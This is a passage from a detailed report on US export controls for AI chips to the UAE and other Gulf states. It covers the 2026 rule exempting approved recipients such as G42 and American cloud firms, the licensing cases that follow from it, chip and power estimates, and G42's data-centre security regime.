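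With the UAE, BIS relies instead on vetting recipients and on cooperation between the two governments. Squire Patton Boggs describes this as a change from trusting a state to trusting specific parties. The UAE has made no commitments to the other members of the regimes, and its status depends on an administrative decision that BIS can revise at any time.

### How BIS kept chips under licence

If BIS had only moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, sellers could have shipped H100s to almost any company there without a licence, because BIS does not enforce the destination requirement for A:5 countries. It therefore had to reimpose the requirement on the UAE, and did so differently for the two classes of chip.

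BIS amended the regulations for the less powerful class "b" chips. The relevant paragraph now names the UAE alongside the three Country Groups and contains the exemption, under which no licence is needed "when the ultimate consignee and all end users are approved entities in the UAE".

BIS left the regulations unchanged for class "a", which includes the H100, because they still contained the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Instead, it announced that it would keep enforcing that requirement for the UAE, except for approved recipients.

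The legal basis for the exemption is less clear for the more powerful chips. Covington points out that the exemption appears only in Supplement No. 8 and in the explanation BIS published with the rule, not in the class "a" paragraph. Covington concludes that BIS apparently means to apply the same test to both classes. Gayed says BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, which could make the difference matter more. An exporter now has to check how the current regulations treat class "a" chips for the UAE rather than rely on the July wording.

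Supplement No. 8 sets no limit on how many chips an approved body can receive, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have limited even a trusted American company to placing 7% of its AI computing power in the UAE. The supplement also contains no security standards for data centres and no requirement to report on customers. BIS or the two governments can still impose conditions through separate agreements, but these would not appear in the list.

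Because the exemption is not a licence exception, a seller sending chips to an approved recipient does not need the signed statement that STA requires. But BIS said in the notice that approval "does not overcome" the controls on end uses and end users in Part 744 of the EAR.

### Who is on the list

BIS approved three kinds of recipient in July 2026. MGX and the UAE's other companies are included here for comparison.

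| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review licence applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
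| State-owned companies, government contractors and other unlisted firms | No | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies is among the broadest. It has no expiry date and lets the UAE's armed forces receive any number of AI chips without a licence, even though BIS first controlled these chips largely because of their military uses in China. BIS did not name the agencies or explain whether departments of the seven emirates count as "government agencies of the UAE". An exporter selling to one emirate's police force, for example, might need to ask BIS.

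State ownership does not make a company a government agency, so Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) advises companies not to assume that the government's approval covers a state-linked customer. The same goes for a private contractor, even one working on a project for an approved ministry.

G42 has a narrower approval than the eight American companies. Its entry covers Group 42 Holding Ltd and one named subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology LLC, while BIS approved all of the American companies' subsidiaries without naming them. The rule therefore might not cover companies in the G42 group other than these two and Core42.

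The eight American companies are cloud providers, AI developers and large technology firms. Nvidia and Anthropic, for example, are not on the list and would have to apply to receive chips for their own use in the UAE without a licence. BIS did not set an ownership threshold for a "subsidiary" in Supplement No. 8. This may cause uncertainty if one of the eight forms a joint venture with an Emirati partner.

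These approvals apply only in the UAE. If G42 built a data centre in Saudi Arabia, an exporter would need a licence to send chips there, and G42 would need one to move its existing chips there from Abu Dhabi. Within the UAE, G42 could transfer servers to Microsoft without a licence because both are on the list, as long as no one else would use them.

### Why MGX still needs licences

BIS's promise to look favourably on MGX applications covers semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. It appears only in the explanation accompanying the rule, not in the regulations. Morgan Lewis stresses that the promise is not itself an authorisation, so each transaction still needs its own review unless another authorisation applies.

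A company that wants to send servers to MGX has a good chance of approval under BIS's favourable policy, but it must still apply for a licence and wait for the answer before shipping. BIS can limit the quantity, attach conditions or refuse. It could also abandon the policy without amending the regulations, although it would then have to explain the change to companies that had relied on it.

MGX can also invest in chips without receiving them. The chip exemption depends on the ultimate consignee and the end users. STA uses the same two tests, and BIS confirmed that under STA the purchaser does not have to be on the list. If MGX paid for servers that went directly to G42 and that only G42 used, the seller would probably not need a licence. The seller would need one if MGX received or used the servers itself.

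### The April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said that the two companies will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date.

The deadline in the regulations is 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, but some law firms have given other dates. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 April 2027. Morgan Lewis describes the deadline as 270 days after 6 April 2027, which would be 1 January 2028.

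The condition that G42 become a US company appears only in the explanation, not in the note in the regulations that sets the expiry date. Read literally, the note would end G42's approval in April even if G42 had met the condition by then, unless BIS issued a notice to extend it. BIS would presumably do so, but G42 cannot safely rely on meeting the condition alone.

BIS also did not define a "U.S. company", and there are several plausible tests:

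- **Place of registration.** Elsewhere in the EAR, a company organised under American law counts as a "U.S. person". If BIS used this test, G42 might only have to set up a new company in a state such as Delaware.
- **Headquarters.** Morrison Foerster reads the condition as requiring G42 and Core42 to become "U.S.-headquartered". This matches how BIS describes the eight American companies on the list, but BIS used different words for the two Emirati ones.
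- **The ultimate parent.** For buyers with links to China, BIS looks at where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Under a similar test, a Delaware company with a parent in Abu Dhabi would not qualify.
- **Majority ownership.** BIS could require American investors to own more than half of the company, wherever it is registered.

These tests would affect G42 very differently. Registering a new company is mostly paperwork, but selling a majority stake could mean giving up control of the UAE's leading AI company. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already had stakes in G42 when BIS imposed the condition, so a minority American holding is evidently not enough.

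G42's public statement welcoming the approvals did not mention its ownership. On 15 July 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. By September, Bloomberg had reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and G42, which had made no final decision, declined to comment on confidential discussions.

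TNW argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only structure G42 would not have to renew. American ownership might remove the current expiry date, but it would not give G42 a permanent right to chips, because G42 would still depend on an entry in Supplement No. 8. BIS could delete that entry, as it could delete Microsoft's.

If the approvals expire, G42 can apply for new ones, and sellers can apply for individual licences to supply it. The expiry note applies to receiving chips, and BIS did not require either company to return or switch off those already installed. G42 therefore has a reason to take as many deliveries as it can before April. The possible expiry also makes longer contracts risky, because a seller that agrees in December 2026 to deliver servers the following May cannot know whether it will need a licence.

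### How a new company applies

A company in the UAE that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, which companies normally use to find out how the EAR apply to something they plan to do. For Supplement No. 8, BIS uses the procedure to decide whether to approve the company for chips, STA or both. American AI companies can apply too, and approval extends to their subsidiaries.

The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days of BIS receiving the request, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS must then notify the applicant within five days and, if the Secretary approves, start adding it to the list. BIS set no deadline for completing the addition. If the Secretary misses the 30-day deadline, the request is not automatically approved.

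BIS considers American national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its compliance record. But it has not explained what an application should contain. Greenberg Traurig notes that the section of the EAR on advisory opinions was not written for this purpose. Latham & Watkins suggests including documents on the company's compliance programme, its organisation and the intended use of the goods.

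The procedure is much simpler on paper than the 2024 procedure for validated data centres. UAE applicants have no published list of requirements to work through. That may save time for companies that officials already know, but less familiar companies have little way to judge their chances.

If G42 needed a new approval to continue without a gap, it would have to apply by 2 March 2027 to receive an answer by 6 April, assuming BIS used the full 35 days. G42 would be wise to apply earlier, because BIS would still have to update the list after approving it.

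BIS expected the July rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950 at roughly half an hour per application. BIS estimates that using an exception takes 1.5 hours on average, so it can take longer than applying for a licence. Exporters benefit mainly by avoiding the wait for a decision and the risk of refusal.

The estimate of 50 is a poor guide to how many chips the rule affects. BIS based it on the wider use of licence exceptions and did not give a separate figure for the chip exemption. One licence can also cover thousands of chips, so a small fall in applications could involve some very large orders.

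### Five shipments

Suppose an American manufacturer has five orders from the UAE, each for 100 servers with eight H100s each. The first order will go to a Microsoft subsidiary in Dubai, which will use the servers in its own data centre. The manufacturer does not need a licence, because BIS approved Microsoft's subsidiaries along with Microsoft. If the subsidiary also wants controlled thermal imaging cameras to guard the building, the seller can send them under STA, provided it completes the paperwork.

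The second order is from G42, which will also use the servers itself. The manufacturer can ship these without a licence until the approval expires in April 2027. It should check that the company receiving them is the one named on the list and not another member of the G42 group. Thermal cameras for the same building would need a licence or a different exception, because G42 does not have approval for STA.

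The third order is from a state-owned oil company that wants servers to analyse data from its wells. Although the government owns the company, the manufacturer needs a licence. It would still need one if a ministry received the servers first, because the oil company would be the end user. The company could apply to join the list, and if BIS approved it for chips, later orders would not need a licence.

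The fourth order comes from a reseller in Dubai that wants to keep the servers in stock until it finds customers. The manufacturer needs a licence, because the reseller is not on the list and nobody yet knows who the end users will be. The manufacturer would not need one if the reseller were only buying the servers on behalf of Microsoft and they went straight to Microsoft's data centre, because the reseller would then be a purchaser, and both the ultimate consignee and the end user would be approved.

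In the fifth order, G42 will receive all 100 servers at its data centre, but an Emirati bank that is not on the list will operate 20 of them. Every end user must be approved, so the manufacturer needs a licence for the order as it stands. It could probably split the order, sending G42's 80 servers without a licence and applying for one to send the other 20. If G42 instead received all the servers for its own use and later handed 20 to the bank, that transfer would need its own licence.

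Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains the separate licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers, which would also apply if the other user were a subsidiary of a Chinese company. To find out whether it applies, the manufacturer has to know who will use the servers after they reach G42's building, and it relies largely on G42 for that information.

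## What the Gulf governments agreed to and how many chips they have received

The UAE gained its chip exemption in July 2026 as part of an exchange that began 14 months earlier. The UAE promised investment, tighter security and a break with Chinese AI suppliers, and the United States promised chips. Saudi Arabia reached its own AI agreement with Washington in November 2025, but its companies still need licences.

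Public figures for AI in the Gulf often mix planned data centres, licensed chips, delivered chips and chips in operation. A government can announce a campus years before the site has power. A licence caps how many chips a buyer may receive, but the buyer may order fewer or wait months for delivery. Delivered chips cannot run until the building has electricity and cooling. The Gulf states have pledged several gigawatts of data centres, while the few confirmed chip deliveries are much smaller.

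### The May 2025 agreement with the UAE

On 15 May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Developers usually describe AI data centres by the electrical power they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The campus would cover 10 square miles and run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it. The department said the computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, which could use it to serve people within 3,200 km, nearly half of the world's population.

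The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Reuters put its cost at $30 billion in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts (MW), a fifth of the cluster, in 2026.

The two governments called their agreement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The Commerce Department did not specify how many chips it covered in its announcement. The best-known figure comes from anonymous sources cited in a Bloomberg report that The Star carried. They said the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority"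 of the advanced chips in the UAE, which is consistent with G42 receiving a fifth.

The UAE agreed to invest one dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it received. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, described the partnership's two halves as the Abu Dhabi campus and Emirati investment in American digital infrastructure. Reuters reported that the UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

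It is unclear whether the UAE has to make matching investments only for chips that go to Emirati companies or also for those that Microsoft and other American firms install there. The first licences suggest that it has to do so for both. A US official told Bloomberg that approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans for matching investment, even though none of the chips were for G42.

The UAE had also promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. It has not broken that sum down by project, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the matching investment is on top of the $1.4 trillion. Al Otaiba (2026), in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, spoke of "a trillion dollars already invested", but that appears to refer to the UAE's existing holdings, not progress on the new pledge. BIS gave a similar figure for those holdings in July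 2026.

According to Bloomberg, an earlier plan had been to approve about 100,000 chips a year. Some American officials objected that the United States had not received enough in return for the increase to 500,000, particularly on China, and that the security conditions lacked detail. Supporters of the agreement answered that the UAE would otherwise turn to China's Huawei. But Huawei was offering Emirati customers only a few thousand older chips, less than 1% of the annual American offer, plus remote access to better ones in China. Washington therefore probably had a stronger bargaining position than the supporters implied.

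### The UAE's first licences and deliveries

BIS issued the first licences under the agreement in the autumn of 2025, nearly five months after the ceremony. Emirati officials had grown frustrated with the pace. Bloomberg's sources said further licences would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans developed. A US official would not give the exact value of the chips or the investment.

The UAE already had some advanced chips before these arrived. The Biden administration had issued some licences for the country towards the end of its term. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, and that licences issued in September allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 dates from 2020, and 60,400 of them are equivalent to roughly 5,000 to 8,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300s, depending on the numerical precision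 used for the comparison.

G42's turn came on 19 November 2025. In its U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*|

The department said that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The companies could presumably choose other chips with the same total computing power.

The figure of 35,000 is somewhat ambiguous because Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that combines one ordinary processor with two AI chips. The department probably meant 35,000 AI chips, since it wrote of "Blackwell chips" and Blackwell is the name of the AI chip's design. If it meant modules, each company could buy twice as many AI chips.

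Even on the lower reading, this was a large approval by earlier standards. Nvidia's published speed for each of these chips is about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 60,000:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion

The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all unvalidated buyers in the UAE to import a combined 790 million TPP over three years. The department approved more than two and a half times that amount for one company in a day.

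Al Otaiba announced on 8 May 2026 that the "first batch of advanced chips" had reached the UAE and that more were on the way, but he did not say how many had arrived. He linked them to the November approval and the Abu Dhabi campus, so he was probably describing the first delivery for that project. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) identified them as Nvidia processors, but its only source for the delivery was the ambassador.

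The chips arrived up to 170 days after the approval. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, had warned in January that an open-ended wait between approval and delivery would reduce the return on the chips, because newer ones soon overtake them. It asked the US government to set a timetable and publish its security requirements.

Al Otaiba also said in May that the first 200 MW would come online "very soon". By early December, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for this capacity and was starting to test their power, cooling and equipment before normal service, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 MW as the capacity due in 2026, but Al Otaiba, Reuters and Khazna all give 200 MW.

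### How the war with Iran helped the UAE's case

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf countries that host American forces. On 26 March, during the war, American and Emirati officials held the first meeting of a working group on the AI agreement. According to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, the American side called its commitments "ironclad", and these included continued access to chips for buyers that could show they met the security requirements. The UAE repeated its $1.4 trillion pledge.

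The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and approached the White House directly after the war began. They pointed to India, which had gained better export treatment after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The UAE's own Major Defense Partner title had not brought it the same benefit.

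BIS accepted the argument in July, writing in the Federal Register notice that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign. BIS did not say whether that role involved bases, intelligence, air defence or something else. The Jerusalem Post called the contribution "military aid" in its headline, which goes further than BIS did.

The vague wording had consequences for the UAE. The day after the rule was published, ProPakistani's *UAE Took Part in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reported that Iran claimed the UAE had taken part in the operation and demanded that it answer for this. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) placed the decision within Washington's wider strategy towards Iran, in which the UAE had a growing role.

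Help in a war is evidence that a government shares some American interests, but much weaker evidence that its companies will keep chips away from Chinese users. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help with Iran did not necessarily show it could "keep a data center secure". The UAE's trade controls and its cooperation with American officials are more relevant to the risk of diversion, but both existed in some form before the war, when BIS still kept the country in D:4.

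The war also made the campus more dangerous to build. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the company's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked.

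Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the remaining capacity would probably be spread over several sites. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the timetable.

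Spreading the data centres out would not require new export approvals, because BIS approved G42 as a company, not a particular site. But American officials would have to visit more sites to check on the chips.

### Saudi Arabia's agreements and Humain's orders

Saudi Arabia's exchange with the United States happened in two rounds. During Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, Nvidia announced that Humain would begin with 18,000 GB300s. The second, larger round came in November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised the kingdom's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion.

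During that visit, the two countries signed a strategic AI partnership that includes the supply of advanced semiconductors. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* also lists several of Humain's deals. The company planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States, and to build up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030 in a joint venture with Cisco and the chip maker AMD. The Commerce Department approved Humain's 35,000 chips on the same day.

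That approval covered about 6% of the planned 600,000 chips. Humain plans to install some of the rest in the United States, so it does not need export licences for those. The National did not report how many chips would go to each country, so the number that still need a licence is unknown.

Humain announced a series of smaller and more definite projects in the second half of 2026:

- In late August it expanded its plans with AMD and Cisco, as Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported.
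- By the start of September it had begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, with the Saudi developer DataVolt (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)).
- In October it invited bids to build a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion.
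- On 22 October it announced up to 84 MW of additional computing capacity with Nvidia.
- On the same day, Humain and DataVolt signed a preliminary agreement with the cloud company Nebius for the Oxagon campus, according to TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026).

The 84 MW expansion is the easiest to express as a number of chips, because Humain estimated that it would hold about 27,000. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the company would begin installing Blackwell Ultra chips, the type in the GB300, in the last quarter of 2026, followed by Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 MW of the total, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

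Humain's existing approval for 35,000 chips might cover much of this 27,000-chip expansion. But each Vera Rubin chip is more powerful than a GB300 and would presumably use more of the allowance, and Humain may have used part of it already. The company did not publish a contract value, and the announcement of a purchase does not show that BIS has licensed it.

Humain's loans give a clearer idea of what it is ready to install. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). About $293 million will pay for chips to fill roughly 25 MW. The other $373 million will pay for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually supply 1 GW, about 40 times as much. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before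 the GPUs* (2026) argues that the kingdom mainly lacks timely power connections.

### Why Saudi Arabia still needs licences

BIS did not explain in July why it left Saudi Arabia in D:4 when it changed the UAE's status. Several of the reasons it gave for the UAE do not apply to Saudi Arabia in the same way, which may partly explain the difference.

The UAE could cite India's example because both are Major Defense Partners, a status Saudi Arabia does not have. BIS also credited the UAE with a key role in the war and did not mention any Saudi contribution. Iran had attacked Gulf countries that host American forces, so being attacked cannot by itself explain why only one of them received the new trusted-partner status.

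The UAE's working arrangement on AI ties its investment in the United States to chip deliveries, dollar for dollar, and BIS noted that the UAE had reaffirmed that commitment. Saudi Arabia has promised to invest a large sum, but published accounts of its AI partnership do not describe a similar link.

Humain's ownership may be another obstacle to its approval. BIS wants G42 to become a US company by April 2027, but Humain belongs to the Saudi state through its sovereign wealth fund and the oil company Aramco. Aramco holds 49%, according to Nexithon Technologies. Selling control to Americans would defeat much of the purpose of a national AI company. BIS could approve American cloud companies and Saudi government agencies without approving Humain.

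The difference in status affects American companies too. AWS expected to open its cloud service in Saudi Arabia in 2026. Its parent company, Amazon, can bring AI chips into the UAE without a licence, but an exporter needs one to send the same chips to an Amazon data centre in Riyadh. This gives American companies a reason to build in the UAE rather than Saudi Arabia, though the risk of attack and the supply of power may matter more.

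The Commerce Department said in November 2025 that it would continue to support exports of American AI technology to Saudi Arabia, so none of this amounts to a refusal.

### Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

The Commerce Department did not include any company from the four smaller Gulf states in its November 2025 announcement. The Middle East Institute suggested that the approvals for G42 and Humain could become a model for the rest of the Gulf. BIS has not yet extended the UAE's list of approved bodies to any of those four states.

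Qatar has the most ambitious plans of the four. In December 2025, Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure. Ooredoo, a Qatari telecoms group, had agreed with Nvidia in June 2024 to put Nvidia's AI chips in its data centres in several countries, including Qatar, Kuwait and Oman. Neither commercial agreement shows how many chips BIS allowed the companies to receive.

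Microsoft announced plans in March 2025 for a group of AI data centres in Kuwait. Bahrain has hosted AWS data centres since 2019, including the one that Iran damaged. Most servers in an ordinary cloud data centre lack the most powerful class of AI chips, so the presence of AWS is weak evidence of Bahrain's AI capacity. Oman appears in the Ooredoo agreement, but there is little other evidence of what it has sought from Washington.

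Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, named the UAE, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Qatar as countries prepared "to invest massively" in AI. He has an interest in such investment because Cisco sells equipment for AI projects. Wealth alone probably doesn't explain why some states have better access to chips than others, since Kuwait and Qatar have very large sovereign wealth funds but the same export status as Bahrain and Oman.

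The number of chips in these four countries is uncertain because the Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications confidential unless the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest. The Commerce Department chose to announce the approvals for G42 and Humain, but smaller shipments to Doha or Muscat could have gone ahead without any announcement.

### Converting chips into power and money

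The figures of 35,000 and 500,000 chips are hard to compare with campus capacities given in gigawatts, because converting one to the other requires assuming how much power each chip uses, including its share of the power for the server, the network and the cooling.

The Middle East Institute estimated that 1 gigawatt would power roughly 500,000 chips, or 2 kilowatts (kW) each. Humain's October figures give a higher number:

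84,000 kW ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kW per chip

The two estimates may count different parts of the data centre. Humain's plan also includes Vera Rubin chips, which may need more power than the GB300. The true figure for a GB300 probably lies between the two estimates.

A reasonable assumption is that each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and networking equipment. Humain's $293 million loan provides a rough check. At 3.1 kW per chip, 25 MW would hold about 8,000 chips, so the loan comes to about $36,500 per chip. The full price is probably higher, because lenders do not usually finance an entire purchase. Humain's Riyadh tender suggests that the building and its power and cooling systems cost about $10 million per MW.

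| Chips | Power at 2 kW each | Power at 3.1 kW each | Hardware at $50,000 each | Building at $10 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (each November 2025 approval) | 70 MW | 109 MW | $1.75 billion | $0.7–1.1 billion |
| 100,000 (G42's reported yearly share) | 200 MW | 311 MW | $5 billion | $2–3.1 billion |
| 500,000 (reported yearly total for the UAE) | 1,000 MW | 1,556 MW | $25 billion | $10–15.6 billion |
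| 600,000 (Humain's plan for Saudi Arabia and the United States) | 1,200 MW | 1,867 MW | $30 billion | $12–18.7 billion |

These estimates leave out power stations, land and running costs. On the same assumptions, 1 gigawatt of capacity would cost $26–35 billion to build and fill with chips, which is consistent with the $30 billion Reuters reported for Stargate UAE.

Filling the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus would take about 64,000 to 100,000 chips, so G42's 35,000 would take up between a third and just over half of that capacity. To fill the rest, G42 needed either another licence or the exemption it received in July. The exemption lets it order the remaining chips without a licence, as long as they arrive before G42's approval expires in April 2027.

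The full 5 gigawatts would need about 1.6 to 2.5 million chips. If the United States approved 500,000 a year and all of them went to the campus, delivery would take three to five years. The UAE would have to match about $25 billion a year in American investment if the agreement covered all 500,000 chips, but only about $5 billion if it covered just G42's share. Over ten years, $25 billion a year would total $250 billion, less than a fifth of the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge.

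The July rule sets no yearly limit, so approved bodies could in principle import more than 500,000 chips. Neither government has said whether the figure in the original plan still applies.

Electricity could limit the campus before chips do. Running the campus continuously at 5 gigawatts would take about 44 terawatt-hours a year. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

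In Saudi Arabia, the chips approved for Humain would fill about one of the two 100 MW projects it began or put out to tender in the autumn. The planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon would need 480,000 to 750,000 chips, 14 to 21 times the number approved. Some of the campus's chips would belong to customers such as cloud companies, which could apply for their own licences.

### Pledges and deliveries compared

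The table shows the position in early December 2026. Companies can receive chips without announcing them, so "unconfirmed" does not mean zero. The planned projects may overlap, so adding them together could overstate the total.

| Country | Pledged or planned | Licensed | Delivered | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW of AI data centres, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE; reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year | Several billion dollars' worth in autumn 2025, exact value not public; up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42; no licence needed for approved bodies since July 2026 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s at Microsoft by November 2025; first batch for the campus by May 2026, number not public | First 200 MW of the campus built but still in commissioning; total at other sites not public |
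| Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW at Oxagon; up to 1 GW with AMD and Cisco by 2030; 600,000 Nvidia chips, shared with sites in the United States | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain; other licences not public | Unconfirmed; Humain planned to start installing its latest order in late 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Qatar | $20 billion joint venture between Qai and Brookfield; Nvidia chips for Ooredoo | Not public | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
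| Kuwait | Microsoft data centres designed for AI; Nvidia chips for Ooredoo | Not public | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Bahrain | No confirmed figure for AI chips | Not public | Unconfirmed | AWS cloud data centres, one of them damaged in March 2026; AI capacity unconfirmed |
| Oman | Nvidia chips for Ooredoo | Not public | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

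## Security and reporting measures at Gulf data centres

When BIS licenses AI chips for a Gulf data centre, it can require the operator to guard the chips, screen the people who use them and send regular reports. The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain came with such conditions. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes them as "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and commits BIS to monitoring compliance, but gives no details.

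Most public information about the measures comes from G42's own announcements, press interviews and short statements by officials. These sources broadly agree on how G42 protects its chips but are less consistent about which protections are already working.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps its most advanced American chips under a set of physical and digital controls that it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). It says it developed the RTE under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. In February 2026, G42 said the controls included restrictions on entry and logins, staff screening, constant monitoring and logging, and "segregation mechanisms". It said they were aligned with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security measures for computer systems.

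Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centres. It keeps the AI servers physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, so that an attacker who breaks into a camera cannot easily reach the servers. It encrypts the computing systems to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption products. G42 also records activity throughout the buildings and can look for changes in computing load that suggest a customer is training a very large model.

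Separating servers from cameras is different from separating one customer from another. G42's phrase "segregation mechanisms" could mean either that customers have different passwords on a shared machine or that they have their own servers in locked cages. Semafor also reports that G42 uses only hardware made by Western nations, to avoid hidden Chinese access. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so this probably refers to the nationality of the suppliers.

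Aligning with NIST's principles is a looser commitment than the yearly outside assessment the Diffusion Rule would have required of validated companies. G42 did not name an outside auditor in its February announcement or say how often it reports to BIS.

After the US-UAE working group met on 26 March 2026, the State Department gave the clearest official confirmation that the RTE exists. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the department acknowledged G42's progress in building the RTE and called it "already operational", so G42 was apparently using it while still adding to it. The two governments also agreed to hold more technical discussions on export controls and investment screening. The department's published remarks do not show whether American officials had tested the RTE. G42 had made a stronger claim in November 2025, when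 its press release, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, described the RTE as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

The RTE is also meant to keep sensitive data under the UAE's control, which may conflict with American oversight. Semafor traces the RTE's origins to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that can require American technology companies to hand over data for a criminal investigation even if they store it abroad. Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* reports that Core42 offers the RTE as a "sovereign wrapper" around public cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, to help government clients meet local data rules. An Emirati ministry might therefore choose the RTE to keep its data away from foreign governments, while American officials want to know how customers use the same machines.

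### Licence conditions and the Microsoft agreement

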